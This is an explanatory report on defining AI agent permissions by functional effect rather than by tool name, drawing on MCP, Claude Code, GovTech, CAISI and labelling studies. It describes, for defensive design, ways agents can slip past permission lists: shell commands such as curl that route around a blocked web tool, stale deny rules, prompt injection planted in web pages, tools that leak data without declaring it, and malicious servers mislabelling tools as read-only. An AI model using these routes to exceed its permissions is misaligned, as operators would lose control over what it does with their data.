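# Classifying AI agent permissions by function rather than by specific tool

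## What does it mean to grant an agent permission by function?

Granting an AI agent permission by function means defining what it may do by the effects of its actions, whichever tools it uses. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, with limited human direction between steps. A tool is a program or interface that lets the agent read or change something outside the model, such as a database query, a web search or a command shell. A permission is a rule about which actions the agent may take, on what resources and under what conditions. Whoever deploys the agent can write its permissions as a list of named tools or as a list of functional categories, which are classes of actions defined by their effect, such as "send data outside the organisation".

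Granting permission by function differs from granting it by tool because tools and effects do not match one to one. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses the example of ChatGPT and Google Drive. The chatbot can reach a user's files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code execution tool that holds the right access tokens. Someone who wants to keep the agent out of Drive therefore has to consider all three tools. A single tool can also have several effects. A shell, for example, can read files, delete them and send them elsewhere. Stein distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, which work in a constrained setting, from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or run arbitrary code. A tool that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency is narrow-purpose.

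Stein counted 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that directly change something rose from 27% to 65% of usage, estimated from downloads, and general-purpose tools drove the rise. This growth is a problem for permissions that list tools by name, because a shell's name gives almost no indication of what an agent will do with it. The number of tools is less of a problem, since any one agent uses only a few.

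### The path of a tool call

A language model cannot send an email or open a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how its Claude models use other software to do this. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The application then runs the operation with those arguments and returns the result to the model, which either selects another tool or writes its answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead. In both cases, the software between the model and the outside world can refuse a request.

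Many applications and services now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets servers offer tools to agents. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes three components. The host is the application the user runs, which enforces security policy and handles consent. Each client runs inside the host and manages the connection to a single server. The server offers the tools and connects to the systems they use, such as a database or a mail service.

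A client requests the server's list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition contains a name, a description in plain language, a schema for the inputs and, optionally, annotations about the tool's behaviour. The client can then call a tool by sending its name and arguments. The definition does not guarantee what the tool will do, and clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

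Behind the server, a further check applies to the credential, which is a key, token or account that lets software use a service. In practice, the credential fixes what the service will allow. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an access token carries scopes such as "files:read" or "files:write". If a client tries to write with a token that covers only reading, the server should return an "insufficient scope" error. A server must also reject tokens issued for a different server. But the protocol makes this mechanism optional, and common practice is looser still. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, describes developers giving agents long-lived keys that open all of a service's functions, and individuals giving agents their own passwords. The service then cannot distinguish the agent from the person, so it applies the person's rights to everything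 the agent sends.

### One agent, two lists

Suppose a company has an agent that prepares a weekly sales report, with tools to query the sales database, search the web, send email and run shell commands. Every Monday the agent fetches the previous week's orders, looks up news about competitors, runs a short script to compute totals and draw a chart, and emails the result to the sales managers. The company could list the agent's permissions by tool or by function, and in both cases the host would block anything not on the list.

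| Step in the job | List of named tools | List of permitted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch last week's orders | `salesdb.run_query` | Read records in the sales database |
| Look up market news | `web.search` | Retrieve public web pages |
| Compute totals, draw the chart | `shell.run` | Read and write files in the report folder |
| Send the report | `mail_a.send_email` | Send messages to addresses inside the company |

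The list of names is easy to apply, because the host only compares the name in the request with four strings, but it is a weak limit on what the agent can do. If `salesdb.run_query` accepts any database command, the entry covers deleting the orders as well as reading them. The sample database tool in the Model Context Protocol specification takes a free-form query of this sort. The email entry covers a message to a rival firm, and the shell entry covers nearly everything. Anthropic notes in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that restricting the web-fetching tool does not cut off the network while the shell remains available, because the agent can reach any address with a command such as `curl`. Even if the sales company removed the email tool from its list, the agent could still send customer data out through the shell.

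The list of effects excludes deletion and outside mail by omitting them, and a sales manager with no technical training could read it and object to an entry. Unlike the list of names, however, a host can't apply it until somebody decides which tools, and which arguments to them, fall under an entry such as "read records in the sales database." A tool's label is the functional category or categories assigned to it. The web search tool is easy to label, but the shell's label depends on the command it is running.

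Working permission systems combine permissions by tool with permissions by function. A rule in Claude Code starts with a tool's name but can add a pattern, so an administrator can allow only shell commands that begin with `npm test`, or only web pages from one domain. Its "Edit" rules apply to every built-in tool that edits files, so "Edit" is in effect a functional category. Anthropic describes patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments as fragile. In its example, a pattern meant to restrict `curl` to GitHub addresses fails to match a request if an option comes before the address.

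### Replacing the email tool

Suppose the company changes its mail provider, and the new provider's server offers a tool named `mail_b.deliver_message`. The agent's job has not changed, but the old email entry on the list of names now matches nothing, and the new tool has no entry. Claude Code behaves this way by design, since a rule that allows MCP tools must name one specific server, and the host ignores any rule that allows tools across all servers. Depending on its settings, the host will ask a person about the new tool, pass the call to an automated classifier or refuse it. The managers get their report late and an administrator has to add an entry, which is inconvenient but safe.

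A prohibition by name fails less safely. Suppose the company runs another agent with broad access and a rule forbidding it to use `mail_a.send_email`. After the change of provider, the rule forbids a tool that no longer exists and doesn't apply to the replacement. Claude Code prints a warning at startup when a prohibition matches no known tool, but not if the name contains an underscore, as every MCP tool's name does in its syntax. Someone reading the file could therefore think the stale rule still protects the company. An administrator can avoid this by forbidding all MCP tools with a wildcard, but the agent then loses the useful ones too.

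The swap can also widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. An administrator might give the new server the old server's name to avoid editing the list. If the list allows every tool on that server, the permission then covers all of the new provider's tools, which may include one that deletes mail or forwards it automatically. The protocol gives little protection because it calls for tool names to be unique only within a single server and lets a server change its tools over time. So the behaviour behind a name can change even if the vendor stays the same.

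In the list of effects, the entry "send messages to addresses inside the company" does not need to change. But someone still has to label the new tool, recording that `deliver_message` sends messages and which of its arguments holds the recipients. A careless label would allow actions that the list omits. The new provider will also issue a new credential, whose scopes may be wider than the old one's. Permission by function therefore moves the maintenance work from the permission to the label. This saves effort when many agents share the tool, because a company with forty agents labels it once instead of editing forty lists.

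### A comparison from export control

Governments have faced a similar drafting problem with goods. Dual-use items are goods, software or technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. An official control list describes items of concern, and an exporter whose product fits a description needs a licence to send it abroad. As the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains, a government may also require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user, under what is known as a catch-all control. The main multilateral list of dual-use items comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime that also keeps a separate munitions list. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the arrangement began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War committee. It has 42 participating states. The WTO describes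 its decisions as consensual and politically binding, and national laws give them force. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* places it among four main regimes; the other three cover nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

The comparison with agents is plausible because the people who draft a control list cannot name products that don't exist yet. They describe technical characteristics and functions instead, so a machine released next year is controlled if it fits the description. Software can be controlled because a developer "specially designed or modified" it to make or use a controlled item, and technical knowledge because it is "required" to reach the controlled performance. A company that permits its agent to "send messages to addresses inside the company" is also relying on a description written today to classify future tools.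 Such descriptions are not always easy to apply. SIPRI reports that states differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", and that both exporters and national authorities can find the term hard to apply.

### Can, may and meant

Arguments about permissions often confuse what a system can do, what it is allowed to do and what it is meant to do. The sales agent's tools and credentials determine what it can do. Stein uses the term "action space" for the set of actions open to an agent. If the agent's database token carries write access, that set includes deleting the orders, regardless of company policy. The agent's permissions determine what it is allowed to do, which here is only to read. Its task determines what it is meant to do, which is to get last week's orders for Monday's report. Anthropic separates permission from purpose in Claude Code. The host enforces the permission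 rules, while instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the host allows.

What an agent can do, what it is permitted to do and what people intend it to do may all differ. Where an agent can do more than it is permitted to do, the permission is only a policy until a host, a credential or some other barrier enforces it. Even then the barrier may be incomplete, and NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or come across an abandoned credential that widens its access. An agent may also be permitted to do more than anyone intends. Suppose the sales agent reads five years of orders, including customers' home addresses, and emails them to a manager who asked for one week's totals. Every call fits the list of permitted effects, because the agent has read sales records and sent a message inside the company.

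The company could narrow its categories to last week's orders and to totals without addresses, but each refinement brings the permission closer to a description of one particular job. A permission that narrow works for a report that looks the same every Monday, but much less well for an open-ended assignment. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of how to establish least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs, when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions the agent will require.

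A label describes what a tool can do, and a permission uses the label to determine what the agent may do. Neither specifies purpose. Export control has separate instruments for capability, permission and purpose. The control list entry describes the item's capabilities, the licence determines what the exporter may do with it, and the catch-all control depends on what the buyer intends. Under a catch-all control, the same unlisted software can need a licence if it is going to a missile programme but not if it is going to a hospital.

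## Which functional categories have been proposed for agents, and why?

A company that defines an agent's permissions by effect needs a list of effects to choose from. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the maintainers of MCP have each published categories it could use, though for other purposes. GovTech wanted a way to assess the risks of whole systems, CAISI wanted a common vocabulary for describing tools, and MCP's maintainers wanted to help a client decide when to ask the user before calling a tool. These different aims explain many of the differences between their categories.

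### GovTech's case against rules for each tool

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which a central team can use to assess all of an organisation's agents in the same way. In this framework, a capability is an action that a system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources.

Khoo and colleagues argue for sorting systems by capability partly because tools don't correspond one-to-one with actions. Google SERP, Serper, SerpAPI and the Perplexity Search API all let an agent search the web, so an organisation with a rule for each tool would have four rules for one action, and two teams using different search tools could face different restrictions. Conversely, GitHub's MCP server lets an agent both commit code and read other people's proposed changes, and a single rule for the server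 would treat the two alike. Because developers keep releasing new servers, Khoo and colleagues expect controls written for each tool to become "obsolete, inconsistent, and overly restrictive". They add that sorting by capability lets an organisation reserve its closest scrutiny for the riskiest systems, and that people without technical training understand the risks of actions more easily than those of tools.

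The framework links each capability to risks and each risk to controls. With file and data management, for instance, an agent might overwrite or delete data without instruction. The controls include withholding write access unless the agent strictly needs it and having a person approve destructive changes. In one worked example, a hypothetical research assistant plans, converses and searches the web, which gives it 38 possible risks. Khoo and colleagues score the impact and likelihood of each one, drop those below the company's thresholds, and finish with 10 risks and 17 controls.

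Singapore's national framework for governing agents refers to GovTech's framework as a source of sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. But Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their approach empirically. They show why rules for each tool would be hard to maintain, though they don't show that organisations make fewer mistakes when they base rules on capabilities.

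### Effects and techniques

GovTech sorts its 13 capabilities into three groups: cognitive (a system's internal skills), interaction (its exchanges with people and other systems), and operational (its work within its own environment). Some capabilities are named for the result an agent produces, and others for the means it uses or a skill it has.

| Group | Named for an effect | Named for a technique or skill |
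|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Planning and goal management; tool use |
| Interaction | Official communication; business transactions; internet and search access | Natural language communication; multimodal understanding and generation; computer use; other programmatic interfaces |
| Operational | File and data management; system management | Code execution |

One way to distinguish an agent's function from its technique is to keep the result the same and change the method. An agent that sends a company's formal reply to a regulator is engaged in official communication whether it calls a mail service or clicks through a webmail page. The technique is "computer use" if it clicks through the page and "other programmatic interfaces" if it calls the mail service.

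Naming permission categories after techniques brings back the problem that functional categories should solve, because it separates actions that have the same effect. In Stein's Google Drive example, the three routes to a user's files would be classified separately as other programmatic interfaces, computer use and code execution. The category "file and data management" covers all three because its name describes the effect.

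Counting capabilities can also mislead when they are named after techniques. Khoo and colleagues regard systems with more capabilities as inherently riskier, especially when the capabilities have a large impact. But an agent with only a shell might be listed as having one capability, code execution, even though it could use the shell to send mail, change files and reconfigure a server. Their controls partly make up for this. For example, running an agent's code in isolation, with network access off by default, limits effects that the label "code execution" doesn't specify.

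Most functions in the cognitive group can't serve as permissions, because a host can refuse a tool call but receives no request when a model makes a plan. Planning and choosing tools belong with the abilities that *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates on a five-level scale, regardless of what the agent is authorised to do. Delegation is an exception, because an agent can hand over a subtask by calling another agent as a tool, and a host can block that call.

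GovTech Singapore has also revised its list. Its *For AI Developers* uses an older version, with a category for reasoning and problem-solving and a single category for tool use and delegation. Its *Elements of agentic systems* merges natural language conversation into the multimodal category, which leaves 12 capabilities. Such changes cause little trouble in a risk assessment, but a company that had written permissions using the old names would have to edit them.

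### CAISI's workshop and its two taxonomies

CAISI, which is part of NIST, held a workshop with about 140 experts in January 2025 and published the lessons that August. The main purpose of a taxonomy, according to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, is communication. An agent's developer could use it to tell other companies what the tools can do, and outside researchers could report flaws by category of tool. The participants identified seven ways to build one:

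- **Functionality:** which actions the tool enables.
- **Access patterns:** whether the tool can reach external resources, and whether it can write to them.
- **Risk:** how severe the possible harms are, whether effects linger or compound, and whether anyone can reverse them.
- **Reliability:** whether a model can use the tool consistently, and whether the tool itself works dependably.
- **Modality:** the form in which the agent uses the tool, such as plain text or commands to a robot.
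- **Monitoring:** how well people can observe the effects, for example through existing logs.
- **Autonomy:** how much discretion the agent has in using the tool without a user's intervention.

The participants did not settle on one approach, since each has weaknesses and several depend on facts outside the tool. The risk of a file-deletion tool, for example, depends on which files it can reach, so two companies could put the same tool in different risk classes. A tool's access and autonomy may also depend on how a developer configures it. Some participants proposed combining several taxonomies, and NIST suggests that organisations may benefit from creating their own. This is practical for a single company, but the more organisations adapt their categories, the less vocabulary they share.

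CAISI published two taxonomies as starting points. The functional taxonomy sorts tools by what they enable a model to do, dividing them into perception, reasoning and action. Perception has one type, sensors, which includes internal databases, monitoring and internet search. Reasoning has three types: planning, analysis (such as calculators and simulations) and resource management, which includes memory. Action has seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, human interaction and agent interaction.

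The split between perception and action is useful for permissions because it separates observing from changing. But many of the action types again name a channel. CAISI lists file operations under running code, so renaming a document and executing an unknown program have the same type. When Stein had a language model apply the taxonomy to public tools, the instructions gave `execute_trade` as an example of a software extension, the type that also includes calendar tools. In GovTech's framework, a trade would be a business transaction. Judging by current use, reasoning matters less for permissions. It accounted for 13% of the tools in Stein's count and about 3% of estimated usage.

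CAISI's access grid combines what a tool may change with whether its surroundings are trustworthy. NIST illustrates the cells with types of agent system:

| Environment | Read-only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval from a document store | Use of a specific application or its interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

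An environment such as the open internet is untrusted because an attacker may have planted instructions in a page for the agent to follow, which is known as prompt injection. "Constrained write" covers both tools that offer only certain interactions and powerful tools, such as code execution, that a developer has restricted. The column is broad enough that it would include both a tool that can only add rows to one table and a tool that can edit every record in an application. NIST invites users to add finer gradations.

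The grid classifies a tool as configured. A database tool moves from "write" to "read-only" when an administrator replaces its credential, even though its name and code stay the same. The grid is therefore closer to an actual permission than the functional taxonomy is. But a vendor can't assign a tool's cell once for all customers, so each company has to label its own tools.

### The four MCP annotations

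MCP's categories travel with the tool. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four true-or-false hints to a tool's definition. Model Context Protocol's schema, in the version of July 2026, gives them these meanings and defaults:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, and not only additive ones | True |
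| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only, which leaves ten distinct profiles, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest. Under Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a read-only tool does not create, update or delete data in any system. An idempotent tool can still be destructive. For example, deleting a named file erases data, but repeating the deletion changes nothing further. An email tool is neither idempotent nor destructive, since a repeated call delivers another copy but erases nothing.

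The open-world hint indicates whether a tool may interact with external entities, as a web search tool does but a memory tool does not. For other tools, the classification can depend on the deployment, because "external" may mean anything outside a corporate network or anything beyond the local machine.

If a server gives no annotations, a client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say they made annotations optional to make it easier for people to write servers. The cautious defaults prevent a client from treating a missing annotation as evidence of safety. They may lead the client to ask the user an unnecessary question, but that does less harm than letting an agent destroy files because the client wrongly assumed a tool could only read them. Many servers have no annotations,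 and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Each hint corresponds to something a client can do. A client can skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, warn the user before a destructive call, retry a failed idempotent call, and check an open-world tool's output for untrusted content. The maintainers want any new annotation to correspond to a client action too, which helps to explain why the vocabulary is so small. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

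### The sales agent's tools in each scheme

The table classifies the sales agent's four tools under all three schemes, with CAISI's two taxonomies in separate columns. The access and MCP columns reflect everything a tool can do. The database tool accepts any command, the shell has network access, and the email tool accepts any recipient.

| Tool | GovTech capability | CAISI function | CAISI access | MCP annotations |
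|---|---|---|---|---|
| `salesdb.run_query` | File and data management | Perception: sensors | Write, trusted | Not read-only; destructive; not idempotent; closed world |
| `web.search` | Internet and search access | Perception: sensors | Read-only, untrusted | Read-only; open world |
| `shell.run` | Code execution | Action: running code | Write, untrusted | Not read-only; destructive; not idempotent; open world |
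| `mail_a.send_email` | Official communication, or other programmatic interfaces | Action: human interaction, or software extensions | Constrained write, untrusted | Not read-only; additive; not idempotent; open world |

The schemes classify web search the same way but differ on the database tool. CAISI lists internal databases as sensors, and Stein's instructions put `get_database_records` in the same category. But `salesdb.run_query` can delete the orders, so accurate MCP annotations would mark it as destructive. "Sensor" describes what the tool is usually used for, while the annotations describe the worst it can do. Permissions have to account for the worst case, because an agent acting on a planted instruction will not keep to the usual use.

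The company could resolve the conflict by giving the tool a read-only credential. The tool's cell in the access grid would then change to "read-only". The annotations might not change, because the server's author writes them and may not know which credential a customer uses.

GovTech's documents differ on how to classify the email tool. GovTech Singapore's guide for developers treats an agent that emails other users autonomously as a clear case of "official communication". Khoo and colleagues limit official communication to messages that formally represent the organisation to outside parties and go out without human oversight. Under their definition, a letter to a customer could qualify but Monday's report to the sales managers could not, even though the agent sends both with the same tool. The letter would no longer qualify if a person approved it first. The report would probably fall under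 "other programmatic interfaces", a category that doesn't indicate that anyone receives a message.

CAISI's taxonomy is ambiguous about email too. Its only example of human interaction is a phone call. Stein widened the type to include messaging, but someone else could reasonably call a mail service a software extension, like the social media interfaces CAISI lists under that type. Two people who both understand a tool can therefore label it differently, which affects how reliably people can apply the taxonomy.

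The shell's MCP annotations are accurate, but they are identical to the defaults for a tool with no annotations, so they give a client no new information. GovTech and CAISI both classify the shell by its technique. None of these labels would let the sales company allow the script that draws the chart but forbid one that uploads the customer list.

### Missing distinctions

The sales company's list of effects included reading sales records and sending messages to addresses inside the company. No category in these schemes matches either entry exactly, partly because the schemes leave out whether data is private. GovTech's file and data management category covers both a public price list and a file of customers' home addresses. Khoo and colleagues consider how sensitive the data is later, when they score a risk's impact. CAISI puts an internal database and an internet search under the same type,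 and the trust dimension of its grid concerns the environment an agent acts in, not the confidentiality of what it reads. MCP has no annotation for private data either, although a proposal on trust and sensitivity was in draft in March 2026.

The schemes also lack a category for sending data outside the organisation, which many companies would want to control. The official communication category is too narrow, since an agent can leak a file without formally representing anyone, and MCP's open-world hint covers receiving data as well as sending it. Even a read-only web search sends the text of each query to the search provider, and an agent could include a customer's name in it.

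Borrowing categories from mobile phones does not solve this problem. *AgentBound* (2025) bases its list of agent capabilities on Android's permissions, leaving out those for phone hardware such as body sensors and merging some specific permissions into more general ones. An agent that retrieves web pages and one that drafts legal documents both need the INTERNET permission. Like the open-world hint, this permission does not separate fetching a page from uploading a file. Android does have separate permissions for reading and writing files on external storage.

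Reversibility is also missing from both of CAISI's published taxonomies, although the workshop's participants included it among the questions for a risk-based taxonomy. MCP's destructive hint is not a substitute. Sending an email isn't destructive, because it only adds a message, but the sender can't undo the disclosure once a rival has read it. Overwriting a file is destructive, but an administrator can easily restore the file if the storage system keeps old versions. GovTech handles reversibility through controls, such as keeping previous versions of files and requiring a person's confirmation before irreversible actions. This is probably better than including reversibility in the label, because whether an action can be undone often depends on the system that receives it.

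Some effects have a category in only one scheme. GovTech has a category for transactions that commit an organisation's money, while CAISI mentions wallets under authentication and has no type for payments. CAISI has a type for physical equipment, but in GovTech's list a robotic arm would have to go in the category for other programmatic interfaces. A company could use categories from both schemes, as long as it decided which category governs a tool that fits several.

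The company would still have to specify what each action applies to. "File and data management" covers every folder, and "human interaction" covers every recipient, but the permission to "read and write files in the report folder" is limited to one folder. The company often sets such limits through a credential, which may not match a broad functional category. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) rejects a grouped permission for internal search because no single credential would grant it.

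## How reliably can a tool be placed in a functional category?

A host that enforces permissions by function depends on each tool being labelled correctly. For a public MCP tool, the person or model assigning the label usually works from the name and description the publisher supplies, and sometimes from the code. These labels are accurate enough to show broad trends, but too unreliable to be the only safeguard on an agent. Even with broad categories, people and models disagree about roughly one tool in five. About one description in ten does not match the code, and many publishers supply no labels.

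### Agreement between people and models

Stein's count of public tools was also a large trial of automatic labelling. Stein collected servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and removed duplicates and servers with no stars on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then screened out entries that were not real servers. This left 19,388 of 73,338 candidates, with 177,436 tools. The same model read each tool's name, description, inputs and a summary of its server, and chose a type from CAISI's functional taxonomy. It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose, and every tool inherited its server's label.

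To check the labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers.

| Question | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action? | 81% | 0.7 |
| Which finer type, if the first answer matched? | 85% | 0.5 |
| Narrow or general purpose? | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Stein calculated it across the validators, so it measures how consistently people apply the categories.

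The correction matters most for the last question. About 21% of the servers were general-purpose. Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on about 67% of servers, so 72% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Someone who called every server narrow-purpose would match the model about 79% of the time. This is a serious weakness for permissions, because a single label can't limit what a general-purpose tool does.

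The 85% figure also overstates overall agreement, because it covers only tools that the person and the model had already classified the same way as perception, reasoning or action. Multiplying the two rates gives full agreement on about 69% of tools.

Labels of this quality can still reveal a large trend. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain Stein's finding that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. The way Stein measured use is a bigger problem. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server that people install for its search tool therefore adds to the action total if it also offers tools that edit files. Action tools made up only 36% of all tools when each tool was counted once.

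If a tool that deletes records is labelled as perception, a host that allows perception tools will let it run every time. Other labelling errors do not offset this one, as they partly would if the labels were used to measure a trend.

People and models seem to agree more when the question is narrower and they can read the code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge whether each of 366 tools was destructive, meaning that any possible call to it could send a message, transfer money, execute arbitrary commands, or erase or overwrite data beyond recovery. The models agreed on 89% of tools, with a kappa of 0.70. When asked what kind of confirmation the code required before acting, they agreed on 95%, with a kappa of 0.93.

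Two people then labelled 60 of the tools, and their joint answer matched the models' on 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled an action destructive and the people judged it reversible or harmless, so the models' mistakes in this small sample were on the cautious side. The label also depends on the definition, since an email tool is destructive under Yao and colleagues' definition but only additive under MCP's. A label is therefore of little use to a company that doesn't know which definition the labeller followed.

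### Descriptions that do not match the code

Even if everyone reads a description the same way, the tool may do something else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They call a tool inconsistent if it meets this condition:

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim)

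Φ stands for the tool's functionality and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, both as described and as implemented. A description is consistent with the code if it states the functionality exactly and declares every effect the code has, even if it also declares effects the code never has.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types, which they illustrate with a tool for searching local files by name:

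| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The tool also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | The description includes cloud storage, but the tool searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description says only "Process local files" |
| Undeclared resource use | The tool first indexes the whole disk |
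| Undeclared change of state | The tool opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Undeclared data leakage | The tool uploads the search query |

One real tool, described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that recognises text in images), sends the whole PDF to an external service. From the description, an administrator would reasonably label it as reading and writing local files. If the sales company allowed its agent to use local files but not to send data outside, the agent could break that rule by converting a confidential contract with this tool, and the label would give no sign of it. The developer may have meant no harm, since using an outside service is an ordinary way to build a converter.

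To find such cases, Shi and colleagues wrote a program that collects a tool's main function, the functions it calls and any sensitive operations. They then asked a language model whether the tool's description and code were consistent and, separately, whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the model reviewed both sets of reasons and decided. On 400 real tools that people had checked, asking only the first question found 47% of the inconsistencies. Asking only the second found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. The combined method found 97%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

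The program flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description. The true rate may be somewhat higher. People checked 200 of the flagged tools and 200 that the program had passed, and found five inconsistencies among the passed tools. If that rate holds for every tool it passed, the program missed nearly 400, and about 13% of the described tools are inconsistent.

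Not every inconsistency would lead to a wrong functional label. One tool is described as a weather forecaster, but its code looks up exchange rates. An agent would get a useless answer, but the label "retrieves public information" would still be correct. Overclaiming, the most common type at 35% of cases, often means that a tool does less than its label allows. It is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. For example, one tool is described as requiring the user to approve each order on a financial exchange, but its code submits orders directly. Undeclared side effects threaten a functional label most directly, and they were the main problem in about a quarter of cases, or nearly 3% of the described tools.

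About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so a company could avoid many of these tools by choosing its servers carefully.

### What a description can predict

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much someone can infer about a tool without its code. Their system gave a language model only the names, descriptions and inputs of 177 tools from 20 popular servers. The system flagged 143 tools that it predicted could pass an attacker's planted instructions to an agent, and predicted how the instructions would get there.

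Reviewers then read the source code. The system had correctly identified the outside source of data for 93.7% of the flagged tools, but its full account of the attack remained plausible for only 73.4%. Another 2.1% of the accounts were partly plausible, and 24.5% were implausible. Accounts usually failed because the tool's description gave too little information about what the tool returns. In 24 of the 38 accounts that failed wholly or partly, the code reduced the outside content to something like an identifier or a count, which is too little to contain an instruction.

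Zhang and colleagues also used controlled attacks to confirm that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable, and their system had flagged 94 of them. They could not show that the other 82 were safe, so this result measures missed vulnerabilities but not false alarms. Descriptions therefore seem better for identifying effects a tool might have than for ruling them out. The results may also be worse for ordinary servers, because service providers themselves maintain 12 of the 20 servers in the sample and probably describe them more carefully than most.

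### How many publishers label their tools

MCP's annotations would spare a company some of this guesswork if publishers supplied them. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from every server with a remote address. Of these 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The census excluded servers that users must install on their own machines.

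Although 74% of the tools had at least one annotation, most of those tools came from a single publisher, Pipeworx. It supplied 45% of all the tools, and every one of its 44,227 tools had all four annotations.

| Share of tools | All publishers | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
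| Marked as destructive, and not as read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The fourth row shows the effect of one publisher's template. The most common profile in the full sample marks a tool as safely reading from the internet, but the most common profile among other publishers is no annotation at all. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so they can't say whether the annotations are accurate.

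Few tools have a meaningful `destructiveHint` value, whether true or false, and this holds with or without Pipeworx. Publishers set the hint on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they also marked as read-only, for which it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value, and most of those were marked as not destructive.

Annotations were even rarer in an earlier sample. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub and found annotations on 325, or 17.5%. Most of the descriptions would not have helped much either, since about 65% stated only the tool's basic function, usually in about a sentence, and just 7% included any security information.

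Missing annotations would matter less if clients applied the protocol's cautious defaults, but few clients use the destructive label at all. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a built-in confirmation step, although their sample leaves a range of 43% to 88%. In 39 of the 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits they examined, a destructive annotation did not affect whether the software asked a person to confirm a call.

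### The dispute over untrusted hints

MCP's designers disagreed from the start about whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. Model Context Protocol's account calls the result a compromise. Annotations became hints that clients treat as untrusted by default, though a client may rely more on hints from a familiar server.

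MCP's cautious defaults make the objection stronger, because an annotation changes what the client does only if it describes a tool as safer than the defaults assume. For example, marking a tool as read-only may let the client skip a confirmation. The operator of a malicious server has every reason to supply such annotations falsely, so a client can't safely act on them unless it trusts the server.

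Relying on hints is much easier to justify when the client has other grounds for trust. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the annotations and can correct them. A client can also combine a hint with other evidence, such as the server's history or a scan of its code. Model Context Protocol's maintainers accept that this is not a guarantee. They argue that a proposed label that is useful only if it is true is really a contract, and that the software that authorises or runs the tool should enforce it.

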